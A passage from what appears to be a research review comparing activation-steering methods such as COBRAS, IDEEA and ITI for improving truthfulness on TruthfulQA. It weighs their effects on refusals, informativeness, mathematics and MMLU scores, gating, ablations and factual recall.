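ITI made more answers uninformative, but the increase came from answers that the researchers didn't classify as refusals. The same pattern was stronger in Llama 3 8B, where ITI cut refusals from 18.7% to 0.3% but raised uninformative answers from 20.8% to 27.6%. The uninformative answers that weren't counted as refusals could be evasive, garbled or refusals in unusual wording, and someone would have to read them to find out.

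On Llama 2 7B, Min-perp reduced refusals by 28 points while truthfulness fell only slightly, from 93.7% to 92.9%. This result is more useful because the model gave true, informative answers to many questions it had previously declined.

Making a model more willing to answer is desirable on TruthfulQA, where the model has often seen the true answer as well as the popular false one. It could be harmful on questions about obscure people, where refusing is the right response, and it works against the abstention that methods such as CASAL try to encourage.

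### What the gains cost

COBRAS raises truthfulness partly by making answers less informative. Dalili and colleagues score the two properties together for each answer, so their results for Llama-3.1-8B can be divided into three kinds of answer. The last two columns show accuracy with the same steering settings on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and on MMLU.

| Method | False | True but uninformative | True and informative | GSM8K | MMLU |
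|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 54.9% | 2.1% | 43.0% | 48.7% | 61.6% |
| CAA | 31.9% | 7.1% | 61.0% | 15.8% | 59.8% |
| ODESteer | 32.7% | 4.8% | 62.5% | 20.4% | 60.4% |
| SphericalSteer | 13.1% | 23.4% | 63.5% | 1.0% | 45.5% |
| COBRAS, no gate | 17.2% | 14.7% | 68.1% | 1.3% | 48.5% |

COBRAS cut the share of false answers by about 38 percentage points. True, informative answers made up two thirds of the difference, and true answers that told the user little made up the rest. SphericalSteer left even fewer false answers, but nearly a quarter of its answers were true but uninformative. ODESteer left about as many false answers as CAA, but more of its true answers were informative.

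All four methods badly hurt performance on mathematics. MMLU scores alone would greatly understate this side effect, since CAA and ODESteer lost less than 2 points there.

Dalili and colleagues then added their simpler gate, based on distance to the false examples, to all four methods.

| Method | True and informative, no gate → gate | GSM8K, no gate → gate |
|---|---|---|
| CAA | 61.0% → 58.6% | 15.8% → 48.9% |
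| ODESteer | 62.5% → 58.2% | 20.4% → 49.5% |
| SphericalSteer | 63.5% → 61.7% | 1.0% → 47.3% |
| COBRAS | 68.1% → 63.6% | 1.3% → 47.7% |

The gate restored MMLU to 61.6% for every method and brought mathematics scores close to their unsteered level, but it lowered TruthfulQA scores by 2 to 4.5 points. It helps a fixed vector as much as it helps the more complicated methods. With the gate, CAA, which uses a fixed vector, scored slightly higher than ODESteer and improved on the unsteered model by about three quarters as much as COBRAS did.

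With its support gate at one setting, COBRAS scored 64.8% on TruthfulQA and 48.6% on GSM8K. These scores summarize the method more fairly than its headline 68.1%, which comes from the version without a gate.

The simple gate is also hard to tune. It cuts the edit to half strength when a prompt's distance from the examples reaches a threshold. Raising this threshold from the 98th to the 99.5th percentile of the distances among the examples increased COBRAS's TruthfulQA score on Llama from 65.5% to 69.2%, but reduced its GSM8K score from 47.5% to 11.6%. On Mistral-7B, the default threshold suppressed most of the useful steering, and COBRAS scored 42.7% on TruthfulQA, compared with 66.4% without a gate.

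### Curvature, strength and tuning

Removing parts of COBRAS one at a time gives a rough idea of what each contributes. These results are for Llama-3.1-8B.

| Version | True and informative |
|---|---|
| Full method, with support gate | 63.6% |
| Flat space instead of a sphere | 61.5% |
| No adjustment of strength to the activation | 34.3% |
| No adjustment, but the same average step size | 50.4% |
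| No support gate | 67.6% |

Replacing the sphere with flat space lowered the TruthfulQA score by about 2 points. It also made the gate much less effective, and GSM8K accuracy fell to 15.1%, so the sphere may matter more for recognising unfamiliar prompts than for making answers truthful. Recomputing the direction along the way helped only slightly on Falcon-7B, where taking ten steps instead of one raised the score from 37.3% to 38.8%.

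The strength adjustment added far more, 13 points, even after the researchers matched the average step size. It relies on a single fixed direction, so a linear method could also use this most valuable part of the nonlinear method.

COBRAS's strength rule isn't enough by itself. SphericalSteer uses a similar rule with a single direction, and it scored below CAA on Mistral and Qwen. Its low informativeness suggests its edits were too strong, so better settings might have helped. Adding COBRAS's rule to CAA, and tuning it just as carefully, would be a more direct test.

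Extra tuning could also favour a new method, because researchers often choose its settings using the test scores. Wang and colleagues measured this effect by choosing settings on the whole evaluation set instead of by cross-validation. Truth × info changed by 0.7 points on average and by at most 3.8, so this kind of tuning can't explain IDEEA's largest gains, but it could explain a lead of 2 or 3 points elsewhere.

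A wider search over steering strengths might have improved ITI's results in the IDEEA experiments. ITI's best strength was 6 on three of the six models, and 6 was the highest value tried. The original ITI experiments went as high as 20, although the two papers may not scale their directions in exactly the same way.

### Prompting and decoding

None of these three papers compares its TruthfulQA results with a prompt written to discourage misconceptions. This is a serious omission because example answers in the prompt beat ITI in the original experiments by Li and colleagues. But the papers allow an indirect comparison. Dalili and colleagues steered base models, which are not trained to follow instructions, while Wang and colleagues used instruction-tuned models with six solved examples in the prompt. The table shows the share of answers that the same judges graded as both truthful and informative.

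| Model family | Base, unsteered | Base, COBRAS without gate | Instruction-tuned with examples, unsteered | Instruction-tuned with examples, IDEEA min-perp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 36.9% | 66.4% | 77.7% | 79.8% |
| Llama 3 or 3.1 8B | 43.0% | 68.1% | 68.9% | 81.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 64.8% | 69.7% | 70.6% | 79.2% |

In all three families, the unsteered instruction-tuned model scored at least as well as the steered base model. The test questions and some model versions differ, and the comparison can't separate the effect of the examples from that of instruction tuning. Still, an ordinary chat model with a good prompt may provide much of the improvement that steering gives a base model. IDEEA's further gains of 2 to 13 points are more relevant to practice because they are in addition to the gains from instruction tuning and the examples.

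Wang and colleagues did test prompts on another task, in which Llama 3 8B divided money between itself and a stranger. They tried to make the model more competitive, equality-minded, self-interested or concerned with total welfare. A system prompt that only named the trait increased the target behaviour by 272% on average, compared with 269% for ITI and 292% for IDEEA's nearest-cluster variant. A prompt that stated the decision rule increased it by 460%. The researchers treat this result as an artificial upper bound because the prompt reveals the scoring criteria. But a user who knows what behaviour they want could write the same instruction.

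None of the three comparisons includes the decoding method DoLa, and its earlier TruthfulQA results can't be ranked against those of the newer steering methods because the models and judges differ.

### Facts, long answers and larger models

Of the experiments in these papers, one by Dalili and colleagues comes closest to testing factual recall. They fitted COBRAS on TruthfulQA, then used Natural Questions and TriviaQA to check whether a model gave its highest probability to an accepted answer or to a supplied false one, without requiring it to write an answer.

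COBRAS didn't improve accuracy on Natural Questions or TriviaQA. With the support gate at its most permissive setting, Llama-3.1-8B's TruthfulQA score rose from 43.0% to 66.3%, but its accuracy fell from 67.1% to 60.3% on Natural Questions and from 87.0% to 84.5% on TriviaQA. A stricter gate kept both accuracies close to their unsteered levels. Mistral-7B's accuracy fell less, and Qwen2.5-7B's scores didn't change, probably because the gate had switched steering off. By contrast, ITI slightly improved accuracy on both datasets in the much older LLaMA-7B.

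None of the three papers sorts questions by whether the model knows the answer, or reports how many wrong factual answers became right. Their results therefore can't be compared directly with the 7–23% of errors that Simhi and colleagues corrected with fixed directions when the model knew the answer.

The largest model in these TruthfulQA comparisons has 32 billion parameters. The open model DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion, and current frontier models such as Claude Fable 5.2 are far more capable than any model tested here. A-LQR's gains rose from 18 points on the smallest model to 29 on the largest, but the two largest models were both from the Qwen family and lost general knowledge. A model that already avoids most misconceptions would have less to gain. Qwen2.5-7B, which had the highest unsteered score in the COBRAS tests, improved by only 5 points.

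Skifstad and colleagues also stopped each TruthfulQA answer at 50 tokens, roughly two sentences. A biography of several hundred words gives a model many more chances to invent a date or a job, and gives repeated edits more time to accumulate.
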